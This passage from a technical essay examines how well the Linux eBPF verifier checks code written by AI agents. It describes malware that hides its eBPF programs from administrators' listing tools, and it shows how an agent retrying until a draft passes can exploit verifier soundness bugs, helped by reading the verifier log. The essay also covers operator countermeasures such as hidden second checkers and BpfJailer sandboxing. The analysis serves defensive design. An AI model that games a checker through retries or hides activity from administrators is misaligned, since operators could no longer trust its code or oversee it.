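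eBPF's restrictions also make its programs unusually easy to check. Most model-written code is in general-purpose languages and relies on large libraries, so a sound load-time check for ordinary Python programs, for example, would probably reject a great many safe ones.

### Safe for the kernel, wrong for the user

People also write programs that pass the verifier and do the wrong thing. Heimdall's developers found an example in BMC, a Memcached cache that runs in the kernel. Two of its functions return 2 for some packets that they should let through. That value means "pass" in a program attached to XDP, but these functions run on outgoing traffic at a different hook, where it means "drop". The verifier doesn't catch the mistake because it accepts any return value at that hook.

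The verifier also doesn't detect malicious intent. Datadog Security Labs analysed LinkPro, malware that uses eBPF to hide its own eBPF programs. Administrators' tools list loaded programs by repeatedly requesting the next one from the kernel. If the next one belongs to LinkPro, its eBPF code replaces the kernel's response with the error that normally marks the end of the list. The tool then stops, so the administrator doesn't see LinkPro's program or any that come after it. Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and Kogias likewise warn in *KrakenGuard* that a compromised process with permission to load eBPF programs can use verified ones to spy on other activity or disrupt the machine.

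Heimdall and MorphSched could test for more than safety because Heimdall had an existing program to compare each new one with, and MorphSched could measure performance. Most requests to a model come with neither an existing program nor a performance measurement. If the model also writes the conditions its program must meet, it can make the same mistake in both or, as in KEN's example, introduce a mistake through the conditions. For a goal like "block attackers without inconveniencing customers", nobody can write down a complete set of conditions.

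### What retries do to a checker

A person may give up after a few rejections, but an agent can keep trying. Suppose each draft has a probability *s* of being safe and accepted, and a probability *q* of being unsafe but accepted because of a bug in the verifier. If the model retries until a draft passes, and the drafts are independent, the probability that the accepted program is unsafe is

q / (s + q).

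With *q* at one in a thousand and *s* at one half, this is 0.2%. If *s* is also one in a thousand, it rises to 50%. If no safe program can do what the user asked, *s* is zero, so any draft that eventually passes is unsafe. The danger is therefore greatest for requests that are difficult or impossible to fulfil safely.

For the verifier, *q* is small but not zero. The fuzzer Buzzer found CVE-2023-2163 by generating random arithmetic, without any understanding of the verifier. An agent could search much more efficiently because it can read the log, which shows what the verifier has recorded about each register. The experiments above measured correctness and performance, not violations of memory safety, so they don't show how often agents trigger soundness bugs by accident.

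Operators could limit the number of retries and record the rejected drafts. They could also run a second checker, such as PREVAIL, and hide its results from the model so that the model can't adapt its drafts to both checkers. The automatic check for most other code is a set of tests that covers only some possible inputs. A faulty program is much more likely to pass such tests than an unsafe eBPF program is to pass the verifier, so retries are a bigger problem for that code.

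### Actions that nobody has modelled

The verifier's guarantee depends on kernel developers correctly describing every function that a program may call. A single omission can break it, as the faulty contract for `bpf_strtol` showed. The verifier also has no rules against some kinds of harm, such as starving a task, so sched_ext watches for stalled tasks at run time and removes the scheduler if it finds one. AKTS makes the interface so narrow that the worst a model can do is choose the wrong policy.

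A coding agent has a far wider interface than an eBPF program. It can run shell commands, install packages or send a request that deletes data on someone else's server. No checker has a complete description of what these actions do, and some of their effects occur on other machines.

Operators can use eBPF to restrict AI agents while they run. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference describe BpfJailer, which uses eBPF programs to enforce limits on other processes. Its developers first built it to give virtual machines with untrusted AI-generated code extremely few rights. AI agents need much looser limits because, according to the slides, they must be allowed to perform most development actions. The verifier checks BpfJailer's eBPF programs, but not the code that an agent writes or runs.

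### Do strict rules cost a model less?

Developers spend a lot of time working around the verifier's restrictions. Of the 72 workaround commits in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, 27 split or simplified programs that exceeded the verifier's limits, and 22 changed the source so that the compiler would produce bytecode the verifier accepts. Agents can now do some of this work. With Heimdall's feedback, they got every translation past the verifier for an average of less than $4 per program, whichever model they used.

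If this is true more generally, designers could impose rules that human programmers would find too tedious. VEP, for example, requires annotations and loop invariants, which a model could write and a small checker could verify. AI tools have already helped write Keel's proofs.

However, people have to maintain the code that agents write. If an agent splits a program into seven parts to satisfy the verifier, someone may later have to find a bug that involves all seven. eBPF programs are also short, usually a few hundred lines at most in Heimdall's collection. To apply similar rules to a large application, developers would also have to rewrite or isolate the libraries it uses, and nobody has yet shown that agents can do that with little effort.
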